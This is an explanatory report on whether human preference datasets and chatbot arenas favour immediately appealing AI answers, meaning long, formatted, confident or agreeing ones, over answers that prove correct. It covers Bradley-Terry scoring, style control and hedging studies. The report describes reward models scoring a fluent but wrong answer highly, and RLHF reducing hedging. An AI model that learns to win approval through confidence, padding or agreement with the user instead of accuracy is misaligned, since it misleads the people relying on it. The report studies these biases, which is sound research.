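# Do human preference datasets favour immediately appealing AI answers over answers that hold up?

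## What preference datasets record and what bias is sought in them

A preference dataset records people's choices between answers from AI systems. Someone types a request, two or more answers appear, and a person marks the one they prefer. Companies, universities and at least one government have published these datasets, and the larger ones contain hundreds of thousands of choices. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them to train models to give the kind of answer people pick and to rank models by how often people pick their answers.

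Both uses treat the chosen answer as the better one. But raters judge what is on the screen, and often no one learns until later whether the advice was sound or the program worked. Researchers have therefore searched these datasets for signs that raters favour answers that look good when they judge them (because they are long, neatly formatted, confident in tone or in agreement with the user) over answers that later prove right.

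### From choices to scores

Preference datasets are made up of preference comparisons, each of which records one prompt, two or more answers, and which answer a rater chose. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) give roughly this as the minimum content of such a dataset. They found that public datasets otherwise differ widely in subject matter, size and method.

A single choice is not much use by itself. To turn many of them into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength score *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

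P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69 per cent chance of winning. Equal scores give each a 50 per cent chance, and adding the same amount to both scores does not change the chances. In practice the scores are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that make people's actual choices most probable.

On a public ranking site, the competitors are the language models themselves, and each gets one score across all the prompts it has answered. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks models this way. Sites often rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On that scale, the gap of 0.8 is about 139 points.

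In training, each competitor is one answer to one prompt. Developers build a second model, usually called a reward model, that scores an answer to a given prompt. They adjust it until the answers people chose tend to outscore the ones people rejected. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. When A scores 0.8 higher than B, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B, so the choices the reward model gave a low probability change it most. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

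The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. Any feature that wins votes raises an answer's score, and RLHF makes features that raise the score more common in the answers. The strength of a preference can also be lost. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic let raters mark how strongly they preferred one answer, but discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The choice of a rater who rather liked an answer's tone could therefore count as much as that of a rater who had spotted a disastrous error in the other answer.

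### Who judges, and for whom

The Anthropic dataset is called HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless". Bai and colleagues hired workers through two online job markets, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, to talk to the company's models. The workers made up their own requests. At each turn they saw two answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked the worse answer. The helpfulness part has about 118,000 comparisons. At one stage, about twenty people had produced around 80 per cent of all the data.

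These workers were playing the user, which Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) call a simulated user role in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A worker who asked for a savings plan might have no savings. The chosen answer usually matters to the worker only until the conversation ends. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered with a single click. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, which favoured quick conversations. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers roughly 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

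Chatbot Arena is a public site that collects votes from visitors instead of hired raters. Visitors enter their own prompt and read two models' answers side by side. They then pick a winner, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one seems better. The models' names appear only after the vote. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77 per cent of the conversations were in English.

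Here the judge and the user are the same person, which is an advantage over HH-RLHF. A visitor with a broken spreadsheet may well use the winning formula, but many others probably never use the answers they vote on. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and the answer to a riddle typed in to test a new model has no practical consequences. Votes on the spreadsheet and the riddle count equally in the ranking.

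Meta built the Community Alignment dataset for another purpose, to capture how people's values differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gathered 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Each annotator chose among four answers at a time, first to prompts from a fixed list and then to prompts of their own. One language model wrote all the answers, and was usually instructed to make them represent diverse values.

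The instructions told annotators to rely solely on their own opinion and to avoid influence from social media trends, news articles "or other sources of information". Read literally, that rules out looking anything up. This makes sense for a study of values, but it is a serious handicap if the votes are meant to track correctness. The quality checks do not fix the problem. In the attention tests only one of the answers was related to the prompt, so the tests identify people who are not reading but not people who missed a mistake. Annotators also may not have had to live with the answers they chose. One prompt of the kind the researchers wanted asks for a company culture statement for a chain of luxury hair salons, and few annotators can have run one. The annotators' own prompts, which the instructions steered towards things that mattered to them, were more likely to affect their lives.

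The French government runs compar:IA, an arena where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report in *compar:IA* (2026) that it collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89 per cent of the data in French. Visitors need no account and are not paid. They vote on the conversation or react to single messages, and then learn which models they were talking to and roughly how much energy the answers consumed. Some visitors bring their own questions, but others may be pupils doing a class exercise. Schools and universities use the site widely, and PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has put it into an AI course that the team expected more than 1.5 million students to follow in 2026.

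Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking shows relative preferences rather than performance on tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who applied the same analysis to the other three datasets, argue that a measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what the protocol asks them to judge. That seems right, and it means that the same bias towards, say, long answers could have different causes in HH-RLHF and in an arena.

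### The vote comes first

Despite these differences, in all four collections people normally vote before any consequences of the answer appear, and nobody adds those consequences to the record later.

The clearest evidence that people vote early in a conversation comes from Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) took 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner and reconstructed the text visible when each voter decided. About 11 per cent of the votes (15,552) came after more than one exchange. Conversations in Chatbot Arena averaged 1.3 turns. A careful voter could run any code in an answer before choosing, but the vote would look the same as one cast at a glance.

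Compar:IA records almost nothing after the vote. About 11 per cent of its conversations continued past that point, and a complaint in those later turns that the code had failed would probably be the closest thing to an outcome in the release. Otherwise the entries contain the conversation, the choice and descriptive details such as the topic, the length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and an estimate of the electricity that the answer used. They don't record whether the answer turned out to be right. Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44 per cent of its comparisons, more than most datasets offer, but the annotators explained their choices as they made them, so the explanations don't show how the answers turned out.

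The datasets lack downstream labels, which would record how an answer turned out after the rating, such as a failed test, a reverted change or a resolved forecast. These labels would also be hard to collect afterwards. Compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers, so no one can find a voter three months later and ask how the answer turned out.

### Two answers to a coding request

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for a script that files each incoming order under a number, and a rater compares two answers. The rater picks answer A, which looks polished, with headings, a comment on every step, and an assurance that the code is ready for daily use. However, its counter returns to zero after 65,535. The shop takes about 720 orders a day, so the script works for three months, and on the ninety-second day new orders begin to overwrite the oldest ones. Answer B, a dozen plain lines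 with one remark about a setting to check, would have kept working.

Length, formatting, confidence and agreement are forms of surface appeal, the properties a rater can notice while judging, whether or not the content is right. A has more surface appeal, while B has durable correctness, meaning that it still proves right and useful when somebody checks it or acts on it later. The two often go together, but they did not in a pair of answers that Bai and colleagues used to test their reward models. The question was how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent account, supposedly from a government website, with 270 electors in all and 250 votes needed to win; the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. This result shows the pattern that researchers are looking for,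 but it is thin evidence about raters, since people wrote both answers for the test and the reward models had learned only from machine-written text. The honest answer was also no help at all.

This report calls that pattern immediate-appeal bias: giving surface appeal more weight, relative to durable correctness, than the rater would give it with full knowledge of the results. A rater who likes headings does not show this bias if they would value the headings just as much knowing how both scripts would fare. A preference dataset cannot show what the rater would have chosen with that knowledge, because the rater never made that choice.

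Discounting means giving a known future outcome less weight because it comes later. If the shop owner knows that A will need ten hours of repair work in three months, and treats this as no worse than nine hours of work today, the owner is discounting. An owner who doesn't know the repair is coming is not discounting.

A rater might pick A because they missed the fault. Or they might have seen it but been a hired worker or a passing visitor, who would not be the one losing orders. A rater who owned the shop and understood the fault might have given the loss less weight because it was three months away. The polish may also have had some value of its own, since comments and headings make a script easier to follow and change.

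Only the rater who gives a known loss less weight because it is three months away is discounting, yet all four raters leave the same record of one prompt, two answers and a vote for A. The value of polish is particularly hard to set aside. Even style control, which adjusts arena scores for length and formatting, does not settle whether voters were wrong to value them. Zilinskas and colleagues note that longer answers in their data may be more complete, so removing the advantage of length can also remove credit for real quality.

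## Length and formatting in arena votes

People who vote in arenas tend to pick the longer answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the longer answer won 72 per cent of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. This doesn't establish that voters prefer length itself, because better models may also write more. Researchers usually try to separate the effects of length and model quality with style control.

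### How style control works

Style control came to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 with a blog post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (LMSYS was the research group that ran the site). The calculation starts from counts. For each answer, LMSYS counted the tokens, the headers, the list items and the pieces of bold text. For each of these four features it then took the difference between the two answers and divided it by their sum:

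(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

The division expresses the gap relative to the answers' lengths. A gap of 20 tokens gives a value of about 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but about 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long. LMSYS then standardised these values, so that 1 means a gap of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary.

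These standardised differences, written *z*, go into the Bradley-Terry model beside the strength scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each coefficient γ applies to every vote on the site, whichever models are competing. A computer finds the strength scores and four coefficients that together make the actual votes most probable. This can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because no model always writes the longer answer. If models win more often when they write more than their opponent, the length coefficient goes up.

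Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of winning are multiplied, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249, and e^0.249 is 1.28, so an answer one standard deviation longer has 28 per cent higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even match, that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent.

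In the earlier example, the models scored 1.2 and 0.4, and the gap of 0.8 gave the stronger model a 69 per cent chance of winning when the answers looked alike. If the stronger model writes 600 tokens and the weaker one 400, the difference divided by the sum is 0.2. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on the site (an invented figure), that is 0.8 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the length coefficient of 0.249 gives about 0.2, which raises the total from 0.8 to 1.0 and the stronger model's chance of winning from 69 to 73 per cent.

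Style control subtracts this length effect from a model's lead. Suppose the stronger model typically writes that much more than its opponent and wins 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of 1.0, or 174 points on the chess-like scale. With style control, the lead is 0.8, or 139 points, and the other 35 points are attributed to length.

### What Arena found in 2024 and 2025

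Length mattered far more than formatting in LMSYS's results. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text. Long answers contain more lists and bold text, so without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients include part of the association between length and votes.

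Controlling for all four features moved some of the models in that ranking, which are now outdated, by several places. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. A version of ChatGPT stayed first. On the prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

LMSYS cautioned that it had observed votes without changing any answers, so something unmeasured, such as a model writing out its reasoning step by step, could make an answer both longer and better.

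In 2025 Arena, as the site is now called, added tone and emoji to the list. A language model rated the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings once the calculation included tone, emoji and formatting, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Very negative answers also narrowly beat neutral ones, which Arena attributed to people asking chatbots to insult them.

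These are raw win rates, so they include any difference in ability between models that write cheerfully and models that write soberly. Arena also reported that positive tone kept its strong effect when Arena removed the formatting features from the regression. This is limited support, because without those features the regression can attribute to tone the effect of any formatting that accompanies it. The harder test is whether tone still matters when the regression includes formatting.

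### Two newer arenas

In RSI Arena, ten AI agents had up to six days to turn the same base model, pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant, into one that people would find useful. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the resulting models. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's style features separately to the 795 votes from the first stage and the 1,096 from the second.

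| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 (95% interval) | RSI Arena, stage 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

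The individual coefficients varied widely between the two stages. Bold text went from a clear advantage to none within two weeks, and the length coefficient more than doubled. The sum of the four coefficients barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.73, so in both stages an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features had about twice the odds of winning. The individual changes are more likely to come from the small sample than from a shift in voters' tastes. A thousand votes seem enough to link presentation as a whole to winning, but too few to identify which features account for the link.

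Longer answers had an advantage here partly because it is reasonable to prefer a full answer to a single sentence. The longer answer won 57 per cent of votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The lowest-rated model in the first stage, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers shorter than 150 characters about a fifth of the time.

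After its agent had seen the votes, that model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against NVIDIA's own version of the assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. Both deficits include style control, which should have removed most of the gain from writing more if the extra length had added only style. This hints that voters valued something in the longer answers beyond style, but the extra training may have improved the model in other ways, and the questions differed between the stages. Longer answers were not the only way to get a good rating, since the model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed at the top of the adjusted ranking.

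The preference for longer answers also appears in an arena run by the company Scale AI, where voters have somewhat more at stake than visitors who try one test question and leave. Verified users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally offers them a second answer to compare. The conversation then continues from the answer they prefer. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 per cent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent.

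Scale AI controlled for loading time as well, and found that slower answers did better. It guesses that users take a long wait as a sign of thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth when Scale AI controlled for length alone. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often used plain text where its rivals used headings and bold type.

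### The French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues have far more data than RSI Arena and measured far more features than LMSYS. Their main formatting analysis used 137,113 of their 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, across 116 models. They standardised the difference between the two answers without dividing it by the sum, so their figures can't be compared with Arena's coefficients. Each figure below is the change in an answer's odds of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead on that feature.

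| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. In these votes, bold text had an association of +20.4 per cent before Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language. The added features accounted for nearly half of that association and almost all of the association for lists. Length itself had an association of +8.3 per cent.

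Among the language features, variety of vocabulary did best, at +16.8 per cent. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by sliding a 50-token window along the answer and calculating the share of distinct words in each window. Unlike most such measures, this one is almost unrelated to the length of the answer. The association held when they left out common function words, or capitalised words as a rough way of excluding names.

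This result suggests that arena voters do more than glance at the layout, because they have to read the sentences to notice varied wording, whereas they can see bold text at once. Varied wording is still a surface feature, though, and could come from precise technical terms or from a fluent writer who is wrong.

Much of the raw pattern came from differences between models. Models that use a lot of bold text also tend to be ones people like for other reasons. When the analysis did not include a separate strength score for each model, the figures were +29.1 per cent for bold text and +32.3 per cent for vocabulary.

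The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large, which both format heavily, fell 48 and 33 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the adjustment barely helped to predict votes. The statistical model with formatting alone predicted the winner 63.5 per cent of the time, and adding length and language raised that to 64.2 per cent. Because the ranking includes so many models, a modest change in score can move a model past dozens of others.

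Voters also seem to want different formatting for different tasks. Code blocks went with 13.1 per cent higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1 per cent lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text went with higher odds for advice (+38.9 per cent) and summaries (+34.7 per cent), but had no clear effect for translation, which rarely needs emphasis. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with keyword rules that nobody has validated, and about a third fitted no category. Even so, a general liking for decoration would not explain why code blocks went with higher odds in coding but lower odds in writing.

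### Longer conversations

Most Compar:IA voters decide after one exchange. Among them, bold text was associated with 30.1 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4 per cent among those who voted after two or more exchanges. After controlling for length and language, the figure fell from 15.8 per cent in the first group to 3.1 per cent in the second. The figure for headers was also lower in the second group. The figures for length and vocabulary were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance.

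One possible explanation for this is that bold type impresses people at first, and then they find out how good the answer is. If that were right, it would be some of the best evidence in any preference dataset that first impressions and later judgments differ.

These visitors chose whether to have long or short conversations, rather than being assigned to them. Suppose half of all visitors are swayed by bold text and half ignore it. The swayed visitors vote straight away for the answer with more bold text, while the others can't decide, so they ask a follow-up question and vote later. Bold text would then have much less effect on votes in longer conversations, even though no visitor had changed their mind.

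People may also continue a conversation because the task is hard or because both first answers were poor, and layout may count for less in either case. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the subject of the conversation did not explain the difference, but they can't rule out the other explanations. They call the contrast descriptive and would like to see an experiment that varies formatting at random while keeping the content fixed, in both short and long conversations.

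Even a clear result would show only that formatting affects votes less once people have read more. In a second exchange, voters usually see how a model handles a follow-up question, but they rarely learn whether a script it wrote will fail in three months.

### Does adjusting improve the ranking?

If voters reward presentation for its own sake, removing its influence should make the ranking better reflect what the models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by using rank correlation to compare three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven capability benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers or automatic scoring. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

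The broadest comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.717, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.703, and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.635. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on all but one, a coding test with only ten matching models.

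None of the differences between the raw and style-controlled rankings was statistically clear, so they don't show that adjusting for formatting makes rankings worse. But there is no sign that it makes them better either, which is weak evidence against the view that the adjustment removes only bias.

The Epoch comparison gives only a little support, though, because it included neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium. On the live site on 27 July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but that can't serve as the check because, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, the belief comes from other evaluations and prior expectations. The benchmarks also lean towards science, mathematics and programming, while the largest group of French prompts asked for explanations.

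### What the length coefficient contains

The difficulty becomes clearer with a second unmeasured ingredient. Suppose that voters respond to the strength of the models, to length for its own sake, and to how completely an answer covers the question. The quantity inside the Bradley-Terry formula is then

s_A − s_B + bL + wC

where *L* is the difference in length, *C* is the difference in completeness, *b* is the pull of length itself and *w* is the weight voters give to completeness. Arenas record *L* but not *C*. If completeness rises by an average of *k* for each unit of length, a regression that includes only length will report a coefficient of about *b + wk*.

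LMSYS's 0.249 could therefore be all *b*, with voters swayed by padding, or all *wk*, with voters wanting fuller answers, which tend to be longer. It could even include a negative *b*. If *b* were −0.1 and *wk* were 0.35, voters would dislike long answers but accept them for the content. All of these give the same coefficient, so collecting more votes of the same sort would not distinguish them.

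Style control removes the entire estimated effect of length and formatting from a model's score. This is the right correction if the effect is pure bias, but if longer answers win partly because they are more complete, it also removes credit for useful content, such as an exception the user needed to know about. The effect is most likely a mix of the two, in which case the adjusted score underrates thorough models and the raw score overrates padded ones.

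When Zilinskas and colleagues split their votes by answer length, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 44.6 per cent higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3 per cent among the longer ones. We would expect this if people wanted answers to be long enough and didn't care about length beyond that. But a crude habit of picking the longer answer could also weaken when both answers are very long.

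Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effects of length and information, mainly using GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. An answer pasted three times over, which added length but no information, lost to the ordinary version more often than it won. Answers written to be detailed won more often than ordinary ones, and deliberately concise answers won less often. GPT-4 was therefore mostly rewarding information rather than length. The same may not hold for people. In one example in the paper, GPT-4 voted for the wordier answer while the human voters preferred the concise one.

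Formatting that appeals to voters may likewise still be useful to them later. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and other pointers helped learners remember material and apply it, although those learners were studying, not choosing between rival answers.

### Training datasets

Length gaps in the datasets used for RLHF vary much more than the arena results suggest, and some are tiny. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and found that chosen answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940. That gap of 16 characters, or about three words, seems too small to be a worrying bias.

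The comparison probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The sample rows that Oprea and Bâra print contain the whole dialogue, including the earlier turns that both versions share. If the averages do too, the 16-character difference comes entirely from the final answers, which are much shorter than 940 characters. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which used about 115,000 selected HH-RLHF pairs, gives 82.2 tokens for the preferred answer and 73.6 for the rejected one, a gap of 12 per cent.

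The table compares that figure with others. The token counts come from *RLHF Workflow* and the word counts from *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). People chose the preferred answers in some of these datasets, and GPT-4 chose them in others.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 173.6 tokens | 88.8 tokens | +95% |
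| HelpSteer | People | 116.4 tokens | 89.3 tokens | +30% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | People | 191.6 words | 159.8 words | +20% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 82.2 tokens | 73.6 tokens | +12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People | 70.4 tokens | 74.6 tokens | −6% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325.4 words | 239.4 words | +36% |
| UltraFeedback, many pairs per prompt | GPT-4 | 279.5 tokens | 211.1 tokens | +32% |
| UltraFeedback, one pair per prompt | GPT-4 | 198.3 words | 175.5 words | +13% |

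The human-labelled datasets range from a gap of nearly double in favour of longer answers to a slight preference for shorter ones. The preference for shorter answers may be partly because PKU-SafeRLHF is about safety, where a brief refusal can be the right reply.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 generally favours length, bold text and lists more than people do. When they removed one formatting feature at a time from answers, GPT-4 chose the version with bold text about nine times in ten. But they didn't run that experiment on people, and the datasets in the table contain different prompts and different models. The AI-labelled rows are useful mainly as a warning that an audit mixing them with human choices may report GPT-4's preferences as human ones.

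The two UltraFeedback rows show that the gap depends heavily on how the pairs are built. The same judge produced the labels in both versions, yet the gap is 32 per cent in one and 13 per cent in the other. *RLHF Workflow* counted about 340,000 pairs, several for each prompt, while Zhang and colleagues used a version with a single pair for most prompts.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that people picked the shorter answer in 40.3 per cent of pairs in Human-155k, a pool of human choices. The researchers then kept only the tenth of the data that an automatic method, TracIn, rated as most valuable for training. In that tenth, people had picked the shorter answer 80.6 per cent of the time. The filtering alone had turned a modest preference for long answers into a strong preference for short ones.

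Length comparisons also depend on the losing answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports almost equal lengths in the preference data for a model called Tülu 3, with 444 tokens for chosen answers and 441 for rejected ones. In the paper's own datasets, built with small and weak models, the rejected answers were generally longer. The paper suggests this is because weak models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, and that repetition is enough to explain why such answers lose, without any theory of human taste.

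An average length gap is therefore a poor measure of what raters want, because it also depends on which models wrote the answers and which pairs the curators kept. Arena regressions at least remove consistent differences between models, which few of these dataset audits try to do.

### Stricter voters

Most of these analyses pool votes from many months, which is safe only if voters keep judging in the same way. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows that Chatbot Arena voters changed how they judged. It analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the period was 17.1 per cent.

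The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Chen and colleagues also found the rise when they compared the same voters over time, so an influx of more critical visitors can't fully explain it. Harder prompts and changes to the site did not explain it either.

Relative judgments were more stable. In 2024, when voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. This is reassuring for rankings, but it doesn't show what voters reward, because Chen and colleagues define the stronger model by the votes themselves. If voters consistently preferred long answers, writing them would help a model count as stronger.

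Pooling is a problem because the extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones. Suppose two models both get a tax question wrong, one at length and one briefly. A voter in 2023 might have chosen the longer answer, which would have raised the length coefficient. A stricter voter in 2024 would reject both, and an analysis of decisive votes, like Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis of the French data, would exclude the comparison. The length coefficient would then fall even though voters' views on length had not changed.

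Chen and colleagues give two possible reasons why voters became stricter. People may demand higher quality before they accept an answer, or they may read more closely and notice more faults. Closer reading would make recent votes a better guide to whether answers are right, but higher demands alone would not, and "both are bad" votes don't show which change occurred. A sensible precaution is to estimate the style coefficients separately for each period, as Huang and colleagues did for their two stages, instead of assuming that the same values fit several years of votes.

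## Confidence and agreement with the user in chosen answers

A program can count the words and headings in an answer, but judging whether the answer sounds confident or agrees with the user takes some interpretation. Researchers have too many comparisons to judge by hand, so they use software to label the answers. Their findings about confidence and agreement therefore depend on how accurate those labels are.

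### Labelling the traits

The simplest way to measure confidence is with a word list. A program searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure" and labels the answer confident or hedged. Anyone can inspect the list, but the program misses confidence expressed in other ways. In the online shop example, the polished script came with an assurance that the code was ready for daily use, a phrase few word lists would include.

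A language model can handle such cases. Researchers show it the user's request and both answers, and ask which answer is more assertive or agrees more with the user. But nobody can inspect the model's criteria as they can inspect a list.

A win-loss margin relates the labels to the choices. It is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has more of the trait, minus the share in which it has less. If the chosen answer is more agreeable in 35 pairs out of 100, less agreeable in 25 and equally agreeable in 40, the margin is +10 points. The margin does not account for other differences between the answers. A regression estimates the effects of many traits together, so it can compare agreeable answers with less agreeable ones that are equally truthful and well written.

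Wrong labels distort the results of both methods. Suppose the software correctly flags a share *h* of the answers that have a trait and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't. If *h* and *f* are the same for chosen and rejected answers, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *h* − *f*, so a real preference looks weaker than it is. But the software may make more mistakes on chosen answers, perhaps because they are longer and contain more phrases to misread. Even if no answer had the trait, wrongly flagging 14 per cent of chosen answers and 12 per cent of rejected ones would produce a gap of two percentage points.

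Truthful answers often agree with the user, because users are often right, so a regression can separate the effects of truth and agreement only if its truthfulness labels are accurate. Suppose raters care only about truth, truth and agreement have a correlation of 0.5, and 30 per cent of the variation in the truthfulness labels is noise. An ordinary linear regression would give truthfulness about 64 per cent of its real effect. It would also wrongly give agreement an effect about 18 per cent as large as truth's real effect. More data of the same kind would not correct these errors.

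### Confidence and hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, read answers that GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models had given to exam questions, and listed 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty. They then searched for these expressions in four datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model: HH-RLHF, two datasets from OpenAI, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. Judging by the last dataset's name, some of the pooled choices may not be human ones.

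| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedging | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters penalised answers that admitted doubt but did not reward emphatic ones, such as those claiming to be 100 per cent certain. Emphatic certainty was slightly more common in the answers that lost. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9 per cent more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 8 per cent less often than emphatic ones and 9 per cent less often than plain ones.

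A plain answer can sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. A rater who prefers a plain answer may therefore be choosing it because it sounds confident enough to rely on.

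Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a human bias against uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than the counts support. The gap is small, with hedges in about 50 rejected answers and 45 chosen ones per thousand pairs. The counts also don't show whether the answers were right. When Zhou and colleagues tested language models on exam questions, the hedged answers were right 32 per cent of the time and the emphatic ones 53 per cent. Raters who avoided such hedged answers would also have avoided many errors. The models were often told to state their certainty, so these figures may not apply to the preference datasets, but they show how a dislike of hedging could be sensible. That dislike does harm when a correct and suitably cautious answer loses to a wrong one stated flatly, and counting hedges can't identify those cases.

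The reward model penalised hedging much more heavily than the raters had. Zhou and colleagues had it score short replies to questions about capital cities, each with a different opening phrase. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies would mean odds of about 360 to one in favour of the plain reply, compared with only a mild preference in the data. The replies contained little besides the opening phrase, so the penalty is probably smaller for answers of normal length. Still, versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more than they expressed certainty before RLHF, and did the opposite after it.

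*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared arena voters' choices in real conversations with the choices of 32 language models. The voters were less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo, favoured answers that supported their own stance, and clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits.

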